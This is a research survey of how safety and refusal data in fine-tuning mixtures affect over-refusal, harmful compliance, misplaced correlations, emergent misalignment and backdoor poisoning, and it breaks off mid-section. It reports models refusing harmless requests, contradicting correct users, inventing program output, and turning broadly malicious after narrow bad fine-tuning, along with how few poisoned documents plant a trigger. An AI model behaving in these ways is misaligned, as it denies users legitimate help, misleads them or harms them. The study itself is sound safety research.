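Many developers start with a chat model that already refuses harmful requests and fine-tune it for a particular task, such as arithmetic or translation. This can weaken its refusals, so they mix in some safety data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, tested this with seven tasks and one safety example for every 100 task examples. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe response. These are the averages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

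| Safety data added | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| Aegis, chosen at random | 7.5% |
| Aegis, longest answers | 53.7% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% |
| BeaverTails, chosen at random | 59.2% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% |

Every row except the first has the same 100:1 ratio, yet the rate ranges from 4.3% to 59.2%. A developer who specified only "1% safety data" could get a model three times safer or three times less safe than one with no safety data.

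DataRx is designed to select the examples that would change the model's behavior the most. It averages the model's internal representations of known refusals and, separately, those of known harmful answers. For each candidate prompt, it measures how much closer the reference answer is to the refusals than the model's own answer is, and keeps the examples with the largest gaps. In a simpler test, Zhang and colleagues paired every harmful prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on prompts that the model had previously answered harmfully made it safer than training on prompts it already refused.

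DataRx chose only from harmful prompts paired with refusals, while the random selection had no such restriction. BeaverTails contains question–answer pairs with human safety labels, and a random draw that ignores the labels could include harmful answers. Part of DataRx's advantage may therefore come from leaving out examples that teach the wrong behavior. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' view that noisy samples caused the bad result.

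They also varied the share of safety data while fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. As models became safer, they generally over-refused more on XSTest. With random BeaverTails examples, however, a larger share made the models less safe. A small amount of Aegis data helped a lot, but adding more sometimes raised the attack success rate again. They suggest that the models overfitted because the selected examples covered too few kinds of risk. The experiment didn't test this explanation separately, but it shows that a larger share of data labeled "safety" doesn't always make a model safer.

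### The form of the answer

A refusal can be one sentence ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that"), an explanation of what is wrong with the request, or both. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, rewrote the same safety examples in all three forms and fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their main experiment used 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, and they repeated it with up to 2,048 safety examples. The table shows over-refusal on XSTest for Llama-3.1-8B, with partial refusals counted as refusals.

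| Safety examples | Refusal sentence only | Refusal sentence and reasons | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 52% | 61% | 29% |
| 512 | 68% | 63% | 25% |
| 1,024 | 76% | 64% | 29% |
| 2,048 | 84% | 65% | 30% |

The amount of safety data matters a great deal when the examples are bare refusals, but hardly matters for this model when they give only reasons. In all four models, 2,048 reasons-only examples caused less over-refusal on XSTest than 256 bare refusals did, so the form of the examples had a larger effect than an eightfold change in their number.

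Under the prior-shift rule, including eight times as many refusals while keeping the other data the same should raise a refusal probability of 52% to about 90%. The observed 84% is close, but the other three models rose by only 10 to 15 percentage points with bare refusals, far less than the rule predicts. The rule describes the probability for each prompt, so it needn't fit an average over prompts exactly. It correctly predicts that refusals become more frequent, but it doesn't reliably predict by how much.

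Training on reasons alone made the models somewhat less safe. With 256 examples, the Llama model complied with 6% of the prompts in one harmful set, compared with 2% for the other two forms, and with 512 examples Mistral-7B complied with 12%. On four benchmarks of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, training on reasons alone gave about the same average results as training on a refusal sentence with reasons.

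Kim and Kim argue that an apology at the start increases over-refusal so much because a repeated opening becomes associated with superficial features of harmful prompts, such as the word "shoot". When they put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reasons-only answer, over-refusal on XSTest rose from 29% to 56%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Over-refusal was 61% with the original fixed refusal template and 45% with 15 different refusal sentences.

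In another experiment, they added the refusal sentence only to answers whose prompts contained a chosen word. When that word was "shoot", about 51 of the 256 answers had the sentence. Compliance with harmless "shoot" prompts, such as questions about photography, fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance with "kill" and "drug" prompts changed by two percentage points or less. Compliance with "money" prompts also fell, from 60% to 42%, so the effect was not limited to the chosen word.

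These experiments make "refusal ratio" harder to interpret. The reasons-only dataset contains almost no sentences that a keyword search would count as refusals, so its measured refusal ratio could be close to zero. Yet models trained on it rarely help with harmful requests.

The form of the request also matters. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) studied models that can answer a question about an image in text or by marking a place in the image. The training mixture for Qwen3-VL-8B had 120 refusals, under 4% of its examples, along with ordinary marking tasks and harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The trained model refused 1.3% of harmless marking requests in a test of social bias. A model trained without the harmless look-alikes refused every harmless marking request in that test.

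Harmless look-alikes that asked for a mark did not prevent over-refusal in text answers nearly as well. When Shayegani and colleagues removed all the text-form safety data, both harmful and harmless, over-refusal on a separate benchmark of text answers rose from 24.7% to 55.0%. A developer who looked only at the overall ratio of refusals to harmless examples would not see that one kind of request had no harmless examples to balance its refusals.

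### Choosing a mixture for several goals

Refusals are only one part of a training mixture, which may also need examples of coding, mathematics and conversation. The compute needed to try every combination grows quickly. Five possible shares for each of six sources would give 15,625 combinations, before ruling out those that don't add up to 100%. In *AutoMixAlign*, Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025) propose adjusting the shares during direct preference optimization instead.

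First, they train a separate specialist model on each task's dataset and record its loss on every example. These losses serve as targets for a single generalist model. If L(θ, z) is the generalist's loss on example z and L(θᵢ, z) is the loss of the specialist for task i, the excess loss is:

E = max{L(θ, z) − L(θᵢ, z), 0}

The excess is zero once the generalist matches or beats the specialist on that example. Training then seeks to minimize the average excess on whichever task has the largest average:

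min over θ, max over i, of (1/|Dᵢ|) · Σ E, summed over the examples z in dataset Dᵢ

This is a minimax problem, because it minimizes a maximum. In practice, the algorithm alternates between the task shares and the model:

1. Start with equal shares for all tasks.
2. Draw a batch and compute the average excess loss for each task.
3. Multiply each task's weight by an exponential function of its excess loss, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. With a simple step size of 1, excess losses of 0.4 and 0.1 would change equal weights to 57% and 43%.
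4. Update the model to reduce the excess loss, then repeat from step 2.

One version uses the weights to multiply each task's loss. The other uses them to decide how many examples to draw from each task, with a small uniform share added so that no task disappears. The second version can be more efficient because it avoids spending computation on examples whose weight is almost zero.

Corrado and colleagues tested both adaptive versions on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. For helpfulness and harmlessness together, pooling all the data gave an average score of 49.4%, equal shares gave 53.2%, and the adaptive versions gave 53.5% and 53.8%. When they added coding, pooling gave 51.0%, equal shares only 45.0%, and the adaptive versions 54.4% and 53.2%. Neither simple rule was reliably better, which is a good argument for adapting the shares. However, the adaptive versions beat the better simple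 rule by only 0.3 to 3.4 percentage points.

The method takes about twice as much compute as one ordinary training run because the specialists also have to be trained, but it takes less than a large set of mixture ablations. Its main weakness for refusal data is the choice of targets. If the safety dataset contains misplaced refusals, its specialist learns them and the generalist is trained to match that specialist. The harmlessness test measured toxicity and included no harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so it provides little evidence about over-refusal. A developer could add such prompts as a separate task, but Corrado and colleagues didn't test this.

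Developers of open recipes mostly choose data mixtures through human judgment and repeated experiments. Corrado and colleagues cite Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, among projects that chose mixtures by heuristics or large ablations. Safety prompts make up 4% of Olmo 3's SFT data. Other developers can use that share as a starting point for how much safety data to include, but it isn't a ratio of refusals to compliance.

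Public safety datasets also differ in whether they include harmless prompts. Of the eight that Li and colleagues compare, four contain only safety examples, two contain only harmless prompts that look harmful, and two contain both. Two developers who each add "10,000 safety examples" from public sources could therefore be adding nearly opposite kinds of data.

### Is there a correct ratio?

It is tempting to combine these results into a recommended number. The ratios, however, don't measure the same thing.

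| Experiment | Ratio | Value chosen or used | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, extra stage | Harmful prompts to look-alikes | 2:1 to 3:1 | Base model, 1.5 billion parameters |
| Li and colleagues | Safety examples to look-alikes | 1:1 | Instruction-tuned, 8 billion |
| Zhang and colleagues | Safety examples to task examples | 1:100 | Chat models that already refuse, 7 to 8 billion |
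| Kim and Kim, main experiment | Safety examples to ordinary examples | 1:4 | Base models, 7 to 9 billion |

The same dataset can have different ratios depending on which training stages are counted. Safety examples make up half of Li and colleagues' 2,400 examples, but only 2.2% of the total if the count includes the 52,000 ordinary instructions from the previous stage. Both figures are correct, but a developer who copied the 50% into a single large SFT run would be doing something very different from what Li and colleagues did.

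The best value also depends on model size. The Huawei researchers found that the same mixture made a 1.5-billion-parameter model much less safe than two larger ones. The data source also matters, as Aegis and BeaverTails show, and so does the difficulty of the look-alikes. Li and colleagues rewrote theirs until a safety classifier flagged them as unsafe or controversial while a stronger language model still rated them harmless. A model may learn more about the boundary from one such example than from many easy ones.

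Changing the training settings can have effects similar to changing the ratio. In the Huawei experiments, longer training on the same data raised refusals of both harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them. Zhang and colleagues found that, in most cases, task-specific fine-tuning damaged safety much more when the learning rate was ten times higher. A ratio tuned on a short run may therefore be wrong for a longer one, as *Aioli* found for other mixtures.

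These experiments support testing several mixtures with the actual model, data and training settings rather than adopting a universal ratio, which probably doesn't exist. Such a local sweep can show whether look-alikes are still reducing over-refusal, how much harmful compliance increases with each improvement, and when more safety examples stop helping. It is best to vary the numbers of safety examples and look-alikes separately, as Li and colleagues did, and to include a few runs that keep the ratio fixed while changing the total, so that an effect of quantity isn't mistaken for an effect of proportion.

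The test prompts should come from a different source than the training data. Distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 2% rate with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 2,300 prompts per mixture, if each mixture is tested on separate prompts. With 500 prompts, a developer can find the region where both errors are low, but can't reliably pick the best mixture within it. Repeating the most promising runs with different random seeds would show how much the results vary when the ratio stays the same.

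## Coverage, and the correlations that overall ratios miss

Take the toy dataset again, with refusals for 300 harmful prompts and answers for 700 harmless ones. Suppose that half of the 1,000 prompts are questions ("How do I ...?") and half are instructions ("Write ..." or "Explain ..."). In one version, harmful prompts are equally common in both formats:

| | Refusals | Answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
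| Questions | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Instructions | 150 | 350 | 500 |

In another version, whoever wrote the harmful prompts happened to phrase all of them as questions:

| | Refusals | Answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Instructions | 0 | 500 | 500 |

Both versions have 30% refusals and the same mix of formats, and every response in both is correct. Those totals still allow anywhere from 0 to 300 refusals among the questions. The refusal rate is 30% for both formats in the first version, but 60% for questions and zero for instructions in the second, where the format alone is a strong clue to whether to refuse.

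Bayes' rule, in the form behind the prior-shift rule, shows what a model could learn from this. In the second version, all of the harmful prompts are questions, compared with 200 of the 700 harmless ones, so the question format multiplies the odds of harm by 1/(200/700), or 3.5. Suppose the format is independent of a prompt's other features within each class. If a prompt's content suggests a 10% chance of harm, the chance rises to 28% when the prompt is a question. When it is an instruction, the chance falls to zero, however dangerous the content, because the dataset has no harmful instructions. A pretrained model probably wouldn't rule out harm entirely, since it has already learned that questions and instructions can make the same request. In the first version, the format doesn't change the odds.

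### Why full balance is out of reach

A developer who notices this problem can fix it by rewriting half of the harmful questions as instructions. But prompts also differ in language, length, politeness, topic and whether they contain code. With k yes/no features there are 2^k combinations, or cells, and full balance would require the right proportion of harmful and harmless prompts in every cell.

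Ten features give 1,024 cells, more than the toy dataset has examples, and twenty give about a million. Even if its examples were spread perfectly evenly, Olmo 3's SFT set of 2.27 million could supply 50 per cell for at most 15 features. Checking features one at a time takes far fewer examples, because 20 features need only 20 tables like the ones above and every example counts in each table. But a combination of features can still predict the response even when none of these tables shows a problem.

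*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a small example from sentiment analysis, the task of labeling a text as positive or negative. In its four training texts, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the answer. A model can still label all four texts correctly by memorizing the word pairs. It would then wrongly label "not very good" as positive because the text contains "very good".

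Balancing the pairs as well would prevent this, but each pair would then appear equally often with both labels, leaving nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that, more generally, a dataset balanced for every combination of words up to the length of its longest text has no learnable signal. They also argue that some correlations are worth keeping, because a model needs default assumptions when a prompt leaves out context. For instance, a model asked who the US president is should name the current one if no year is given.

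Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in their combinations of words, so balancing refusals across every combination would mean answering half of the requests for help poisoning someone. Someone therefore has to decide which features should affect refusals and which shouldn't. They can't decide this from the dataset alone, because in the second version above, the question format predicts refusals about as well as many genuine signs of harm do.

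### Finding misplaced behavior with SURF

Such a correlation can arise by accident, because developers usually combine datasets from different sources and each source has its own style. *When More is Less* (2023) found that combining data from two hospitals could make a medical model worse. When the disease was more common at one hospital, the hospital became a clue to the diagnosis. Balancing the disease rate between hospitals often helped, but not always, partly because the researchers discarded data to do it. Balancing helped more consistently when they kept the size of the dataset fixed.

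*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem in language models. Developers assemble post-training data from chunks, each meant to teach one behavior, such as writing code or correcting a user's mistake. A chunk contains many examples where the behavior is appropriate but few where it isn't, so the model may connect the behavior to an incidental feature of the chunk, such as its formatting or vocabulary.

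Their tool SURF searches for the results in a finished model. It needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial systems. The search starts with a written description of a misplaced behavior, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a long list of prompt attributes, such as "the query is in Russian". It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw up to five attributes and have a language model write a prompt that has all of them. Do this about 360 times.
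2. Send the prompts to the model under test, and have another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the behavior. A score above 70 should mean a clear failure.
3. Keep the highest-scoring prompts found so far.
4. Give each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that have it, and draw attributes in proportion to these weights in the next round.

Scores usually level off after 5 to 15 rounds. Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 searches in parallel, because each search tends to settle on different attributes. For three of the five behaviors they tested, the table shows the share of 75 final prompts that produced the failure.

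| Model | Unneeded code | Unwarranted contradiction | Refusal of a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15% | 39% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 12% | 13% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 4% | 13% | 100% |
| Tulu 3 | 47% | 85% | 97% |

These figures come from a search for failures, so they show how easily SURF found each kind, not how often users would encounter it. When Murray and colleagues rephrased the best prompts 20 times and sampled 100 answers to each version, the average failure rate was still in the tens of percent for most behaviors, so the failures didn't depend only on the exact wording. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions its Claude models receive in its own apps, greatly reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them.

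Some of the failures are strange. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Haiku 4.5 called the sum incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. It also wrongly answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 trials, but in none of the trials of "Is (2+5)=7?". Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers. The companies' training data isn't public, so outsiders can't trace these failures to their source.

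### Tracing it back to the data with TURF

Tulu 3's training data is public, and for this model Murray and colleagues used a second tool, TURF, to look for the source. A language model first writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response. An embedding model turns the descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers, and the prompt descriptions are grouped into 25,000 clusters. For a bad answer, TURF then works backward:

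1. One language model describes the answer without knowing what is wrong with it. A second, which does know, picks the descriptions that best account for the failure.
2. For each of these, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses.
3. It looks up the prompts that came with those responses and counts how often each cluster of prompt descriptions appears.
4. It reports the feature of the failing prompt whose cluster has the highest count.

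The result is a correlation of the form "when the prompt has this feature, the model does that". The count isn't adjusted for how common each cluster is in the whole dataset, so a very common feature could score highly without being the cause.

The clearest case is in Tulu 3, whose training prompts include about 11,000 from CoCoNot, a dataset that teaches the model to push back on users. Roughly 250 of these prompts contain false attributions of inventions, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the responses correctly deny them. The trained model also denies true attributions in questions of this form. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replies that he did not invent it.

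An inspector would pass all 250 examples, and they barely affect any overall ratio because they make up less than 0.03% of the 940,000 examples in the SFT set. The balance that matters is among questions of the form "When did X invent Y?", where false premises with rebuttals apparently far outnumbered true premises with answers.

Another 220 prompts train Tulu 3 to say that the Allen Institute for AI made it. The trained model sometimes says the institute made other companies' models too. The training data lacks questions about who made those other models.

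A third case comes from a collection of mathematics problems that makes up 6.8% of the SFT set. In this collection, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other math datasets, and 65% of the responses use SymPy, a Python package for algebra. Tulu 3 cannot run Python, so its responses sometimes include made-up program output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to math problems from another source without changing their meaning, the model's use of SymPy rose by 50% and its accuracy fell, because the made-up output was often wrong. The effect persisted after Tulu 3's later reinforcement learning on mathematics.

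Vocabulary can have a similar effect. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in one coding dataset, and the trained model tends to produce code when a prompt uses formal language. A prompt's layout can also matter. When Murray and colleagues gave 1,500 logic questions the layout of Tulu 3's data-extraction tasks, Tulu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. The new layout hardly affected Qwen2-7B.

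TURF also found plainly bad training data. Some examples answer simple questions with short stories, including a question from a parent who wanted to encourage a child to read. Tulu 3 does the same in about 8% of its answers to such prompts. Reading the examples one by one would have caught this problem, but not the one with the invention questions.

### Removing examples or adding balancing ones

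Murray and colleagues ran mixture ablations to test whether the invention examples caused the false denials. They trained models on varying numbers of false-invention questions and true ones with correct answers, then measured how often each model denied a true attribution. Removing rebuttals and adding true questions each reduced the denials. Leaving out the rest of CoCoNot also reduced them, so examples in other formats had contributed.

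The models still rejected more than 90% of false attributions in every case, so at least by this measure, the fix preserved most of the behavior that the 250 examples were meant to teach. Either fix makes the form of the question less predictive of the response, but adding true questions also shows the model how to answer them.

A harmless phrase shows a more gradual version of this. More than 100,000 Tulu 3 examples contain two-part math problems whose solutions end with "I hope it is correct", and the trained model often ends its own solutions that way. When the training data didn't include the phrase, the model never used it. Changing the share of solutions with the phrase changed how often the model used it, as expected from training with cross-entropy when the solutions to many similar prompts end differently.

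Such correlations persisted through later training stages and in larger models. Direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others, and Murray and colleagues couldn't predict which. The correlations they tested also appeared in all three sizes of Tulu 3, from 8 to 405 billion parameters, though most consistently in the smallest.

### Matching harmless prompts to harmful ones

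For refusals, the harmless part of a harmful prompt is the obvious source of unwanted correlations. A request for help making a fake testimonial video contains the harmless phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video". In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from such prompts and keep everything else. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one and retrieve documents legally.

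After ordinary safety training, a Llama 3 model refused 71% of these cleaned-up prompts, up from 4%. Xue and colleagues then reworded the prompts in three steps, each version less like the original, and the refusal rate fell to 45%. So refusal had spread to harmless prompts, especially those that resembled the harmful training data.

They then used the cleaned-up prompts, with helpful answers, as the harmless part of the training set. The table compares 248 of these with about 22,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset.

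| Share of prompts refused | Alpaca, about 22,000 | Matched, 248 |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math problems | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| General user requests | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| Hard harmless look-alikes | 99.85% | 59.21% |

The matched examples did far better with about one-ninetieth as many prompts. They made the model slightly less safe, with harmful compliance rising from 0–1.4% to 2–8% on three tests. The setup partly explains the size of the difference. The training loss weighted the harmful and harmless parts separately, so the numbers of examples don't translate directly into a ratio. Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which would miss refusals worded differently. Still, with 22,000 harmless examples, a shortage of them can't easily explain a 96% refusal rate on math problems.

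### A filter that leaves a gap

Even careful quality control can create a coverage problem. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political propaganda and manipulation but answer factual questions about politics. They generated refusals by giving the model harmful prompts with an added instruction to refuse. A second model, WildGuard, checked each response, and they kept only the prompts that produced a refusal.

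This is a sensible per-example specification, and every example that passes it should be a refusal. But with one attempt per prompt, the filter dropped 8,009 harmful prompts, or 19.88% of the pool. The model had answered these even when told to refuse, so they may well have been the prompts where it most needed training. Retrying with progressively stronger instructions left only 79 failures, or 0.20%. López-Ávila and colleagues don't claim that retrying improved the final model, and none of the ways they tried to fill the gap was clearly best. Even so, the loss of a fifth of the prompts is a reason to record what a filter removes.

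Training on the repaired refusals alone made the model safer, but it also made the model refuse many harmless prompts. After four epochs, refusal of the targeted political prompts had risen from 9.47% to 84.75%, and unsafe responses on three broader tests had fallen from 26.26% to 0.14%. But over-refusal on XSTest had risen from 2% to 74%. The training set had about 40,000 refusals and no harmless prompts, so a model could fit it perfectly by refusing everything.

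To mark the boundary between prompts to answer and prompts to refuse more exactly, López-Ávila and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that share a subject and differ only in the kind of request. In one pair, the prompt to answer asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy. The prompt to refuse asks the model to argue that the agency's enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation.

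In a separate comparison, they added the harmless halves of about 5,000 pairs to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs. The model wrongly refused 4.16% of the harmless prompts, down from 32.94% (443 fewer prompts). It also correctly refused fewer of the harmful ones, 87.72% instead of 91.88% (64 fewer prompts). Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each kind of error is, as it did in the refusal-ratio sweeps.

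The effect was in the same direction in a second model. A verified version of the harmless halves reduced boundary over-refusal from 53.0% to 4.6% in Qwen3-8B and from 82.0% to 28.7% in a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On XSTest, however, over-refusal stayed at 13.2% in the first model and rose slightly, from 18.0% to 19.2%, in the second. The new examples helped almost only with the kind of prompt they covered. Over-refusal on XSTest fell when the researchers added harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words, such as "targeted killing" in a paper on international relations. All of these experiments concern one topic, so the effect sizes may not carry over to others.

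### Groups, individuals and the slices in between

Researchers who study algorithmic discrimination faced a similar problem with groups of people rather than kinds of prompt. A common rule, statistical parity, requires a decision such as a loan approval to be equally frequent in each group. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) showed how a system can satisfy this rule and still treat individuals unfairly. A firm could interview the right number of minority candidates but deliberately choose unqualified ones, then use their poor results to justify future discrimination. An advertiser could show an ad equally often to two groups, but choose people likely to want the product in one group and unlikely to want it in the other. The toy dataset with misplaced refusals fails in the same way, since it has the right number of refusals for the wrong prompts.

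Dwork and colleagues proposed treating similar individuals similarly. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two individuals, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different, and let M(x) be the probabilities of the possible decisions for x. The rule is:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

D is the difference between the two sets of probabilities. If a model either refuses or answers, the refusal rates for two prompts at distance 0.05 could differ by at most five percentage points. The rule protects every prompt, but it needs a distance that reflects harm. If d measured wording, the rule would force similar refusal rates on "How to kill a python process" and a similarly worded request for help with a murder. Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that finding a suitable distance was one of the hardest parts of their approach, and suggested that a regulator or civil rights organization might propose one.

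A third option, between requiring a property on a few large groups and requiring it for every individual, is to list many overlapping slices and require it on each. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, motivate this with an example that resembles Schwartz and Stanovsky's four texts. If a system approves exactly the Black men and the white women in an evenly divided population, the approval rate is 50% for men, women, Black people and white people, but zero for Black women. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common methods for making a model fair on single attributes often leave substantial violations in practice for groups defined by combinations of attributes.

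Kearns and colleagues note that no imperfect classifier can be fair to every possible group, because it is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it misclassified. They therefore require fairness only for groups that a simple rule can define, such as combinations of listed attributes.

Equal rates may be the wrong property to require on these slices. Requests about weapons are probably harmful more often than requests about cooking, so a good model should refuse more of them. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposes an accuracy requirement instead, called multicalibration. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that the event happens in about 20% of the cases to which it gives a 20% probability. Multicalibration requires this separately within every slice on the list. If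 a classifier estimates whether prompts are harmful, about 20% of the medical prompts it scores at 20% should be harmful, and the same should hold for Spanish prompts and for medical prompts in Spanish.

### What a list of slices costs in data

A long list of slices requires surprisingly few examples, because each example counts in every slice it belongs to. Combining d yes/no attributes gives 2^d groups, but Kearns and colleagues note that estimating the rates for all of them to within an error ε takes only on the order of d/ε² examples. Going from 10 to 20 attributes therefore only doubles the data needed, although the number of groups grows about a thousandfold.

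The catch is in how they measure the error. Their rule multiplies a slice's share of the population, α, by the gap between its rate and the overall rate, β, and requires:

α · β ≤ γ

With γ = 0.01, a slice containing 20% of the prompts may be off by at most five percentage points. A slice containing 1% may be off by any amount, so Tulu 3's invention questions, at less than 0.03% of the data, would have had no protection. Finding the worst slice in a large family can also be computationally intractable, although Kearns and colleagues found that standard learning methods worked well enough on a real dataset with 18 protected attributes.

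Protecting small slices costs much more. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that their method needs a number of samples on the order of:

log|C| / (α^(11/2) · γ^(3/2))

Here |C| is the number of slices, α is now the allowed calibration error, and γ is the share of the population in the smallest slice. Going from a thousand slices to a million only doubles the requirement, but reducing the smallest slice from 10% to 1% of the population multiplies it by about 32, and halving the allowed error multiplies it by about 45.

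Later methods need fewer samples. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, when the number of slices can grow as the allowed error ε shrinks, the best possible method needs about 1/ε³ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ordinary calibration needs about 1/ε². With ε = 0.05, that is 8,000 samples versus 400, before constants. But this result again weights each slice's error by its size, so protecting rare slices still takes extra samples.

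These theorems assume random samples, but a developer who writes training data doesn't have to sample at random. Estimating a refusal rate to within five points with 95% confidence takes about 385 prompts from the relevant slice. If that slice makes up 1% of the prompts, a random sample would need about 38,500 prompts to include that many. A developer can instead write the 385 directly, which is the approach behind both the boundary pairs and the matched harmless prompts.

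For refusal data, a specification might list topics, languages, request formats and the combinations that matter most, and require a minimum number of both harmful and harmless prompts in each. A minimum is better than a fixed ratio because it lets topics differ in how often requests are harmful. But it protects only the listed slices, and few people would have thought to include questions about who invented what. Searching a trained model with a tool like SURF can help find slices to add before the next training run.

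## Diluting bad examples: when the share matters and when the count does

Checking every example in a large dataset is rarely practical, so a developer might instead set a limit such as "at most 1% of the examples may be bad". This distributional specification assumes that 99 good examples largely cancel the effect of one bad example, whatever the size of the dataset. In some experiments, good data had this effect. In others, a few hundred documents implanted a behavior no matter how much good data the dataset contained, so a fixed percentage would allow more harm as datasets grow.

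### Emergent misalignment

A bad example can teach a model more than the mistake it contains. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data is called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect from incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder for a reviewer to catch, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong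 advice.

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning to look for a cause. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits this activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. One feature that became more active in the misaligned models normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

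Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. Imitating a bad one lowers the training loss on incorrect answers by making them more probable, but the model also adopts the rest of that character's behavior. If so, correct answers in the same dataset should counteract this change, because a bad character is unlikely to give them.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually avoided the problem while keeping more than 90% of task performance.

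### How much incorrect data it takes

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000 examples. With subtly incorrect health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the examples were incorrect. With insecure code, it appeared only at 75% and was mild. They warn against treating 25% as a safe limit, since earlier work had changed models' behavior with much smaller fractions. The feature linked to bad characters also became noticeably more active at 5% incorrect data, when the measured misalignment was still zero.

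*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) describes a similar experiment on GPT-4o, again with 6,000 examples per run. It concludes that 10% to 25% incorrect data can make harmful answers about ten times as common, but its tables don't support this. The second column below shows the share of coding answers that were poor or dangerous. The other two show the share of harmful answers to general questions, first for obviously incorrect training data and then for subtly incorrect data.

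| Incorrect training data | Bad answers about code | Harmful general answers, finance models | Harmful general answers, legal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 75% | 29% | 9.5% / 5.0% | 2.3% / 0% |
| 90% | 49% | 22.5% / 38.9% | 29.7% / 46.5% |

The original GPT-4o gave bad answers to 4% of the coding questions, and training on 10% or 25% incorrect data barely changed that rate. General misalignment appeared only at 75% incorrect data, and models trained on code showed none at any share. The health table repeats the finance figures exactly, so it adds no evidence.

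The quality of good answers did fall early. Graders rated 89% of the original model's finance answers excellent, but only 16% after training with 10% obviously incorrect data. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the incorrect data, because the point labeled "100% correct" is GPT-4o without fine-tuning. Training on 6,000 correct but plainer answers might also have lowered the ratings.

Both studies kept the total at 6,000 examples, so the share and the number of bad examples rose together (1,500 at 25%, 4,500 at 75%). Harm rose steeply over some range, but the results can't show whether it depends on the share or the number. Testing that requires changing the amount of good data while keeping the amount of bad data fixed.

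### Backdoors and the near-constant count

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, did this with backdoors. A backdoor is a behavior learned from training data that appears only when a particular trigger is in the prompt. In their main experiment, the trigger made a model write gibberish. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each combination of model size and dataset size, they did three runs each with 100, 250 and 500 malicious documents, which produced 72 models.

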